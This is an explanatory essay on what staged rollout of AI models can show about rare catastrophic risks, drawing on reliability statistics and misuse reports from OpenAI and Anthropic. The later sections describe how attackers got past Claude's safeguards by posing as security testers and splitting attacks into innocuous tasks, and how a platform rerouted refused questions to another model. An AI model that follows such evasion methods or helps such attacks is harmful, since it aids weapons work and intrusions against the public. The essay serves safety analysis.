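# What the staged rollout of AI systems can show about catastrophic risks too rare to measure

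## What is staged rollout, and why can it not measure the chance of a single catastrophe?

Staged rollout is the practice of widening access to a new AI system in steps, called stages. Each stage gives a fixed set of users fixed permissions for a fixed time. A gate is the decision about whether to go on to the next stage, together with the evidence the developer requires for it. Engineers used staged rollout long before AI companies did. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), a paper about self-driving cars, describes the usual pattern, which is to start at a small scale with reasonable confidence that the system is safe enough for it, then treat the safe operation that follows as grounds for a larger scale.

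AI developers widen access in several ways, often more than one at a time. The simplest is to add users, starting with the company's own staff, then a few partner firms, then anyone who signs up. A developer can also keep the same users and add tools or permissions, so that a model that could only answer questions can now run code or spend money. It can let the model work alone for hours instead of minutes. Or it can release a weaker version before the stronger one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) over nine months. A developer cannot recall published weights, but one that runs the model on its own computers can narrow access again if a stage goes badly.

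Restricted first releases are now common. According to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google said on 30 September that it would, for now, release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group.

Suppose such a stage runs for three months without a catastrophe. The developer then has some exposure, meaning use counted in tasks, conversations, users or time, and a clean record, meaning exposure without a catastrophe. How strongly the clean record suggests that the next stage will be safe too depends on how rare the harm is.

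Frequent harms are easier to measure than rare ones. Waymo runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas and had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, it reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same places, a difference of 55 crashes. It publishes no such comparison for deaths alone because it has not yet driven enough miles for a difference to reach statistical significance.

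Road deaths can be counted over the long run, and society tolerates them while the count builds up. A single-event risk is the risk of a harm so large that even one occurrence is unacceptable, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. Nobody can learn its rate by waiting for cases, because the first case is the catastrophe, and until then each stage of a rollout can only give a count of zero.

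### The rule of three

A record of zero catastrophes gives some information about how likely one is. Suppose each use of a system has the same unknown chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that *n* uses all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we call a result surprising when its probability is 5% or less, a clean record becomes surprising once *p* is large enough that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so this value of *p* is about 3/*n*.

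Under the rule of three, after *n* independent trials with no event, the upper 95% confidence bound on the chance of the event per trial is roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for interpreting reports of zero complications. A hundred operations without a death rule out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above about 3%.

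Take an AI service with 100 million uses and no catastrophe. The bound is 3 in 100 million per use, which sounds tiny. But the next stage may hold a billion uses, and at that rate a billion uses would bring 30 catastrophes. The 30 is an upper limit and no forecast; the true rate may well be zero. The trouble is that very different true rates would mostly have produced the same clean stage:

| True rate per use | Chance that 100 million uses stay clean | Expected catastrophes in the next billion uses | Chance of at least one |
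|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 million | 5% | 30 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 37% | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |

A system with a catastrophe rate of one in a billion has a 90% chance of getting through the first stage without a catastrophe, but more likely than not it will then cause one in the second. A system ten times safer has a 99% chance of getting through the first stage. The developer needs to know which of these systems it has, because the harm must not happen even once, but a first stage without a catastrophe hardly helps to tell them apart.

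By the same arithmetic, to claim with 95% confidence that the expected number of catastrophes in the next billion uses is below 0.1, a developer must show that the rate is below 1 in 10 billion uses. That takes 30 billion uses without a catastrophe, thirty times as many as the next stage itself. But each stage of a rollout is usually larger than all the earlier stages combined, so the developer will usually have a record of fewer than a billion uses.

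### What software and car engineers found

People who certify aircraft already know this problem. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the requirement that critical systems on a passenger aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Strict as this is, they point out that it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

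Littlewood and Strigini then asked what an observer with no prior opinion could conclude from failure-free running. After *t₀* hours without failure, the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*), so the system has an even chance of running without failure for as long again. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours from testing alone would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free running, or about 114,000 years. A classical calculation gives a result within an order of magnitude of this. If the next stage has ten times the exposure of the last, the formula gives a 9% chance that it will be free of failures. Nobody should believe that figure for a real system, because everyone has some prior opinion about a real system. But it does show that most of the confidence people feel after a quiet stage must come from something other than the absence of failures.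 Littlewood and Strigini point out that anyone who wants to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that the median is a million hours must, in effect, believe it before starting.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion in the same year by a different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They started from a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

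AI companies have far more copies of their product in use than aircraft makers did, so they can accumulate hours of use much faster. A hundred million people who use a model for an hour a day put in ten billion hours in 100 days. This isn't a real advantage, though, because the same people will put in another ten billion hours over the next 100 days, each with its own chance of disaster. Hours also accumulate this fast only after the developer has released the model to everyone.

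A better objection is that developers repair the faults they find during a stage, so the system at the end is safer than the one that produced the record. But repairs bring diminishing returns, because engineers find and remove the common faults early, leaving those that almost never appear. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a command and control system, engineers had spent 22 times as long on testing by the 40th failure as the estimated mean time to the next one. By the 130th failure, they had spent 70 times as long. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program's repair record that its engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

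Developers also stack safeguards, hoping that if a dangerous request gets past one, another will stop it. If three layers each fail one time in a thousand, all three fail together one time in a billion, but only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, each with a failure rate of one in 100,000 per hour. Independence implies joint failures at a rate of around one in ten billion per hour. If the real rate is a thousand times higher, a century of testing would still most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly believe that the versions fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. There is little reason to expect a model's trained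 refusals and a filter placed in front of it to fail more independently, since both may well miss the same oddly worded request.

The best-known version of this argument is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than American drivers do. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, at 77 and 190 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without any would be enough to show that the cars do no worse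 than human drivers on those measures.

The benchmark in that study is lenient, because a car would pass by matching human drivers, who kill roughly 32,000 people a year in the United States. Each tenfold cut in the tolerable rate requires ten times as many miles, and the tolerable rate for an engineered epidemic is much lower than for fatal crashes.

### Why misuse of AI is harder still

So far we have assumed that the trials are independent and alike. Bishop and colleagues explicitly make this assumption for cars. They model a series of demands on the system, each with the same probability of a mishap, whatever happened on the others. They judge this a tolerable approximation when mishaps on the road are rare, but it is a poor one for people who try to misuse an AI model.

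Of 100 million conversations, nearly all concern recipes, homework, code and letters, and do not test whether the model would help a competent person make a weapon. If 200 people with the skill and the intention each made one serious attempt and failed, then *n*, the number of relevant trials, is 200, and the bound is 1.5% per attempt. The developer does not know whether there were 200 such attempts or none. The attempts also depend on one another, because once somebody posts a wording that gets round the model's refusals, thousands of others can use it the same afternoon.

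Attackers can also choose when to act. *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini's 2021 talk on driverless cars, mentions deliberate attack but sets it aside as too hard for the time being. That is reasonable for road traffic, where hazards such as rain and pedestrians aren't planned attacks. But someone who has found a way to misuse an AI model may have good reason to keep quiet until the model has better tools or more reach. The early stages of the rollout would then show no sign of this misuse, because the attacker is waiting.

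The system also keeps changing, which Strigini acknowledges his own models leave out. They assume constant conditions, although manufacturers keep updating their vehicles. Butler and Finelli point out that if the chance of failure varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point of interest, which takes even more testing. Even Waymo's 271.3 million miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, are a total over many software releases. AI developers replace models within months and adjust safeguards in between. A more awkward problem is that every gate is a decision to change who uses the model, what it can access or how widely it is deployed, so the existing record was collected under different conditions from the ones being approved. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

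Industries that face this problem have mostly stopped asking for a measured chance of catastrophe. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators require no statistical proof about design faults and instead check that manufacturers followed demanding practices. The British nuclear regulator requires a two-part argument that covers the quality of production and independent checks, including statistical testing. This general kind of argument is called a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo makes a safety case before it releases a new configuration and uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards.

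A safety case for an AI model rests on premises far more specific than a rate, for example that testers would have found a dangerous ability if the model had one, that staff would notice a serious attempt at misuse within hours, and that the people with access are roughly the people the developer had in mind. Any of these can turn out to be false in a week without a catastrophe. Butler and Finelli saw the same asymmetry in experiments on highly reliable software: "negative results are possible, but never positive results." An experiment could expose a wrong assumption about how programs fail, but no practical experiment could confirm a right one. A stage is therefore best judged by which premises of the safety case it could show to be false, given its users and length, and by whether anyone would notice.

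## How much does a stage without an accident add to confidence?

A developer with a good safety case still has to allow for the chance that the case is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, reduce this to one line of arithmetic. Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a catastrophe per use is at most *qL* (L for low), and the people deciding on the release give this conclusion a probability *pL* of being true. If it is false, the chance per use may be much higher, up to some worst rate *qH*. The risk on the next use is then at most

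*pL* × *qL* + (1 − *pL*) × *qH*

Here 1 − *pL* is the prior doubt, the probability before a stage begins that the safety case is wrong. In their example, *qL* is one in a billion, *pL* is 99% and *qH* is one in a thousand, which gives a risk of about 1 in 100,000. All but about a ten-thousandth of this risk comes from the second term.

So the developer gains almost nothing by lowering *qL*, because most of the risk comes from the prior doubt. Even if *qL* were one in a trillion, the risk would still be about 1 in 100,000, whereas cutting the prior doubt from 1% to 0.1% would bring the risk down to about 1 in a million. If a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests in testing, raising that to 99.99% lowers *qL*, but the test requests may still look unlike a real attacker's. Outside experts could spend the same month looking for a mistake of that kind. If they find one, the developer can repair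 the argument or hold the model back, and if they search hard and find nothing, the prior doubt falls.

How large the doubt should be depends partly on history. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Engineers had carefully checked both of these expensive systems. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 10% of newly certified airliner models have one accident per 100 flights instead of the certified one in 10 million. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model then accepts about a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident on a flight.

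There is no comparable history for AI models, so the figure has to come from judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries this on a small fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. Experts can put a probability on each basic premise, and the paper combines these probabilities by either adding the doubts or multiplying the confidences. With either method, ten independent premises at 99% each leave about 90% confidence in the conclusion, and reaching 95% would take about 99.5% on every premise. The 1% prior doubt about a whole safety case in the example above is therefore generous to the developer.

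A developer can also lower *qH* with a fallback argument that the risk would be limited even if the main argument were wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, find that even fallbacks supporting only modest levels of safety improve the bound during early operation. If the main claim is that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, the fallback might be evidence that staff would notice anyone it did help and cut off their access. Lowering *qH* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would reduce the risk in the example to about 1 in 10 million. But the fallback has to hold in the cases where the main claim fails, so it helps little if one mistake would undermine both.

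British nuclear experts had to do something like this in the early 1990s for the Sizewell B reactor. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and the experts could not agree that the evidence showed it met that target. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported it.

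### How the bound moves as clean uses accumulate

Updating a probability on new evidence normally requires a full prior distribution, in this case a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail about a new system. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask the expert only for a claim about the failure rate and a degree of confidence in it. They then find the distribution consistent with both that gives the most pessimistic answer. Engineers call this method conservative Bayesian inference.

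In one example, an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Before any use, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 95, because there might be a 1% chance that the system always fails. After only 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance falls to about 1 in 1,700. The run has ruled out a system that always fails, and the worst case is now a system that fails once every few dozen demands.

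Progress then slows. Bishop and colleagues calculated in 2024 that an assessor who starts with 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free demands to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. Further use cannot bring it below 1 in 100,000, because the assessor never claimed a lower rate.

The 2011 formula implies that, after *n* clean uses, a small prior doubt *d* adds at most about 0.37 × *d*/*n* to the risk of the next use. Ten times as many clean uses cut this part of the bound by a factor of ten, but if the next stage also has ten times as many uses, the two changes cancel. For a single-event risk, the relevant probability is that the whole next stage passes without a catastrophe, and calculating it requires its own worst-case distribution. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that using the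 worst-case distribution from a different question always errs towards optimism.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop and colleagues (2022) do the calculation for a whole future period. They use the term "confidence bootstrapping" for starting small and expanding after safe operation. The main input is *P*, the prior probability that the system is free of the fault that could cause an accident. A system without the fault will never have that accident.

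*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) had already used this idea to explain how regulators can reasonably approve the software of a new aircraft. Flight tests may provide only 1,000 flights, while a successful type may make 100 million or more. But the tests have to support only the first six months of flying by a small fleet. If those months are safe, they support the next six with a larger fleet. The paper offered this explanation as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible and what values of *P* they would give.

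Bishop and colleagues calculated how large *P* must be for a given level of confidence that the next stage will pass without an accident. If past exposure is *T* and future exposure is *kT*, the answer depends only on *k*:

| Next stage compared with all use so far (*k*) | *P* needed for 95% confidence | *P* needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 times as large | 0.92 | 0.98 |
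| The same size | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| One fifth as large | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| One twenty-fifth as large | 0.07 | 0.53 |

To be 95% confident that a stage five times as large as all earlier stages combined will pass without an accident, a developer must have been 92% sure before the rollout that the fault was absent. The accident-free record adds only the other three percentage points. It adds 13 points if the next stage is as large as the earlier stages combined, and it provides most of the confidence only if the next stage is much smaller than that.

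A 5% chance of an accident may be tolerable for a small fleet of test cars, but not for an epidemic. The paper does not work out what remains when the prior doubt is already small, but this follows from its formula. Write *d* for the prior doubt, 1 − *P*. Suppose that a faulty system has a chance *x* of getting through the past exposure *T* without an accident. At the same rate per use, it has a chance *x*ᵏ of getting through the next *kT*. The probability that the system is faulty, has stayed quiet so far and then causes an accident in the next stage is therefore

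*d* × *x* × (1 − *x*ᵏ)

The exact risk is this divided by the probability of the clean record, 1 − *d* + *dx*, which is close to 1 when *d* is small. Since nobody knows *x*, a cautious assessor uses the value that makes the risk largest, given by *x*ᵏ = 1/(*k* + 1). Spreading the doubt over several failure rates cannot raise this maximum, which is reached when all the doubt is on a single rate.

For a next stage as large as all past use, *k* is 1 and the risk is highest when *x* is one half, where it equals *d*/4. For a stage ten times as large, the risk is highest when *x* is about 0.79. A fault with that *x* had a 79% chance of staying hidden until now and has a 91% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next stage, so the risk is about 0.79 × 0.91 × *d*, or roughly 0.7*d*.

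With a prior doubt of 1%, the worst-case risk is thus 0.25% for a stage of the same size and about 0.7% for one ten times larger. If the catastrophe were an epidemic that killed a million people, a 0.7% chance would mean 7,000 expected deaths. To reduce the larger stage's risk to one in a million, the developer would need a prior doubt of about 1.4 in a million, and no existing argument about an AI model justifies a doubt nearly that low.

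Without any record of earlier use, the worst-case risk would be *d*. A stage without an accident reduces it to a quarter of *d* if the next stage is no larger, but only to about 0.7*d* if the next stage is ten times as large. If every stage is ten times as large as all earlier use combined, the worst-case risk stays at about 0.7*d* however many stages pass without an accident.

This may seem too pessimistic, since a real fault is unlikely to have exactly the worst-case rate. Suppose instead that the doubt is spread evenly over ten powers of ten, so that a rate between one in a million and one in 10 million is as likely as one between one in a billion and one in 10 billion. If the rates that matter for the next stage lie well inside that range, the risk of a tenfold larger stage is about *d*/10. A prior doubt of 1% then still leaves a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and this estimate depends on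 an assumption about the spread that nobody can check.

Growth also shortens the calendar time that an accident-free record covers. With *k* = 5 and a constant number of vehicles, two months without an accident support ten more. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, a year without an accident supports only about another year and a half. AI services can grow much faster. Suppose 1,000 people use a model for 100 days, and the developer then opens it to 100,000. At the same use per person, the larger group reaches five times the past exposure in five days.

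### Which of the model's conditions fail for AI?

These figures assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Bishop and colleagues think this may hold for a self-driving machine in a mine or factory, but that for cars sold to the public it may hold only between upgrades. For AI, the assumption fails at every gate. The past uses also have to be a fair sample of the future ones. Summer driving gives little information about how a car will perform in winter, and use by company staff gives little information about what will happen when people try to abuse a model. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the engineering standard IEC 61508 is stricter and accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions.

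Somebody also has to notice every accident and record it correctly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a car's safety monitor whose log may show that the monitor made a mistake without showing whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. They find that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Even with a detailed log, it can be hard to tell whether the monitor needed to brake, because analysts have to work out what would have happened if it hadn't. An AI developer who bans a suspicious account likewise has to work out what the user would have done. A person who got dangerous help during a stage may also not act on it until long after the stage has ended.

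It is also unclear whether *P* can be large for an AI model. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a complex driverless car has no dangerous faults, though they see more hope for a very simple safety monitor. For an AI model, the answer depends on what the safety case claims. A model might lack the knowledge needed to help with a particular weapon, and then the chance that it gives that help is zero. If the case instead relies on safeguards to stop every determined attacker, it can support a low failure rate at most, not zero. Bishop and colleagues' simple formula still works with a low rate, but only if the next stage is short enough for that rate to add little risk.

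### Does bootstrapping put the public at risk?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of driverless cars, rejects the approach. He argues in *SCSC Talk: Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that using a first period without accidents to justify further testing exposes other road users to undue risk. He makes the same objection to phased software updates and to "probably perfect" arguments, which, like the calculation above, start from a probability that the system has no critical faults. His slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that these schemes "won't work the way you hope they will" and that testing cars on the road without a driver is itself unsafe.

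Koopman proposes building confidence from one stage to the next on the safety case, the argument that the system is safe, instead of on the miles driven. Bishop and colleagues describe his wider approach as one in which developers keep updating the safety case as they learn from operation, using near misses and other early warning signs as well as accidents. A single near miss can then matter more than a million uneventful miles if it contradicts a premise of the safety case.

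Bishop and colleagues argue that their method limits the risk. A company that must stop at the confidence horizon, the point up to which its record supports the required confidence, cannot expand faster than its evidence justifies. It can also use the pause to collect other kinds of evidence. They state that the method "does not create evidence out of thin air", and they see its modest claims as an advantage because outsiders can check them.

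This is a good defence for cars. The company can stop the fleet after the first serious crash, so a small fleet limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt. For a single-event risk, stopping after the first accident is too late. If the fault exists, conditions stay the same and nobody finds it, it will eventually cause the catastrophe. Over an unlimited future, the total probability of catastrophe is therefore *d*, whether the developer widens access in two steps or twenty. Smaller steps help only by giving people more time to find the fault in some other way. That favours Koopman's alternative, though it does not make the calculation useless, since *P* has to come from the safety case anyway.

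### A vaccine whose rare harm did show up

Wider exposure can reveal a rare harm when the cases are separate and somebody counts them. American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, on 31 August 1998. In earlier trials, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage caused by part of the bowel folding in on itself. So did 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. A State of Oregon health bulletin gives a p-value of 0.67 for this difference, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about two times in three.

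CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* records that doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception among infants given the rotavirus vaccine by 7 July 1999. That month, CDC recommended postponing vaccination and the manufacturer stopped distribution. In October, an advisory committee withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. Investigations estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants and found no increase in risk more than three weeks after a dose.

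At that rate, the trials would have produced only one or two extra cases, too few to distinguish from the usual number, since the condition affects 1 in 2,000 to 3,000 infants in their first year. The 15 reports came from about 1.5 million doses, according to Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine*. At three doses per infant, at least 500,000 infants had been vaccinated, and we would expect 50 to 100 extra cases among them. Doctors had therefore reported only a fraction of the cases, but enough to prompt an investigation.

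Large trials of two newer rotavirus vaccines showed no link with intussusception, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that monitoring after approval found an even rarer harm, one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants. Doctors could recognise each case, the vaccine did not change from one month to the next, and officials could still protect other infants after the first 15 reports. Some misuse of AI, such as fraud, also consists of many separate cases that do limited harm, so a wider release can reveal it in much the same way.

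## What misuse has release revealed that nobody had planned for?

Before a developer releases a model, its staff list the kinds of misuse they expect and write rules, tests and filters for them. After release, some people try to use the model for things that nobody at the company had thought of. The company has logs of their requests unless the customer has arranged otherwise. When a filter flags a strange request or someone outside the company sends a tip, investigators read through the account's history to work out what the person was doing. If they find a new kind of misuse, the company can add it to its rules, train a filter to catch it and write a test for the next model.

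A single case is enough to prove that the list was incomplete.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. It held back the larger ones for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, and versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion came out later that year. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that it released the two largest because it had found minimal evidence of misuse and had learned about useful applications and responsible publication from its research partners and from discussions with people in other fields.

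So OpenAI learned more about good uses than bad ones from the early steps. Because it had published the weights, people could run GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI had no logs to read. The model may also have been too weak to be worth misusing. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that GPT-2's longer texts often turned into gibberish.

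People still disagree about what GPT-2's quiet release meant. In 2025, OpenAI suggested that its caution had been excessive. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that the company had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. He worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would have it keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

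OpenAI learned much more from GPT-3. From June 2020, it gave developers access through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to a model on OpenAI's computers, so its staff could see how people used the model. In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Brundage and seven colleagues wrote that they had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, often in ways other than those they had feared most. They had prepared for political disinformation and, with the programming model Codex, for malicious software. But they also found spam promoting dubious medical products and people using GPT-3 to act out racist fantasies.

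OpenAI limited the length of the text GPT-3 could produce because past influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study with longer texts showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and the staff came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, could be the greater risk. They also admitted that they had been slower to act against misuse when they had no clear policy on it.

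### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

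Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes how, a few months earlier, the company had found criminals using Claude for large-scale extortion, though people still directed that operation closely. Anthropic had expected attackers to hand over more of the work, but not this quickly and on this scale.

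The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Their sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually triggered detection. A more patient group could have avoided triggering it. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts, but it has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran unnoticed. Afterwards, the company improved its filters for cyberattacks and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

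A year later, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations in the spring of 2026 and got inside at least 14.

### Weapons engineers and biologists

The fullest account of misuse in 2026 is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes six cases in China, Russia and Yemen involving software for conventional weapons, a category missing from the previous year's reports.

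In the Yemeni case, a cell used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to work on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. Its members hid the purpose of the work and spread it over many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's investigators found the cell during a search for weapons work and banned its accounts, but by then it had built simulation tools that did not need Claude.

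Anthropic does not say how long the cell was active. It does say that some Russian freelancers started building software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026, so they had at most three and a half months. Of the nine accounts linked to them, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic has since added filters for explosives and weapons development, and its testers have written new tests of weapons engineering and of finding people from fragments of information.

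The biological cases are closer to the single-event risks discussed so far. Anthropic had designed its biological filter mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. But the people it found were practicing scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models, and several had links to states.

In May 2026, the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to work at a military institute, altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts that month, but the operator returned within days.

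A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to two weak models, which the company judges gave limited, mostly clerical help. The filters had much less effect in the other three cases. Two involved new toxins with possible medical uses, a subject the filters were not designed to block. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour, which the filters allowed because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

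Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably tell a medical researcher from a weapons researcher by their questions. The company now argues that developers should offer advanced biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked, and should keep enough data to investigate misuse.

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims cannot be verified. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But Anthropic itself does not claim that the scientists meant harm or see the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Outsiders have confirmed parts of some non-biological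 cases. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that had researched the radio station involved.

### Influence campaigns with real employees

The misuse that OpenAI feared in 2019 eventually occurred, but it involved more people than OpenAI had imagined. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a fake research centre in Latin America, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT for internal reports and public material, and they hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Politicians in several countries probably commented publicly as a result, which OpenAI had not seen before in an influence campaign it stopped.

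A separate operation from Iran used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to real news outlets under seven invented names. The outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts led the company's investigators to a fake institute with copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. But each developer sees only part of such an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models for different parts of the work.

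### Who is in the first group of users?

All these people were using models that were open to the public. A first stage has far fewer users, and very few people are both able and willing to start an epidemic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one user in a million is such a person and that users join independently of one another. A group of *n* users then includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ. If the developer vets its users and turns away nine in ten of the dangerous ones, the rate among those it admits falls to about one in 10 million:

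| Users in the stage | Chance of at least one, without vetting | Chance of at least one, with vetting |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | nearly 100% | 63% |

If one user in a thousand wants to send spam, a stage of 10,000 users will include about ten spammers, and the developer will probably hear of them. But a stage of that size has a 99% chance of including nobody who could and would start an epidemic.

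Suppose also that only half of these people try something during the stage, while the rest wait, and that staff notice half of the attempts. With a million unvetted users, the chance that the developer finds out about even one attempt falls from 63% to 22%.

A quiet stage is therefore only weak evidence that there are no dangerous users. A developer might start out thinking it equally likely that one user in a million is dangerous and that none are. After a quiet stage of 10,000 users, the probability that dangerous users exist falls from 50% to 49.75%, even if none of them would have waited and staff would have noticed every attempt. After a quiet stage of a million users, with half of the dangerous users waiting and half of the attempts going unnoticed, it falls to 44%.

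Attackers don't join a staged rollout at random. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed, but the case shows that a restricted stage can attract the people it is supposed to keep out.

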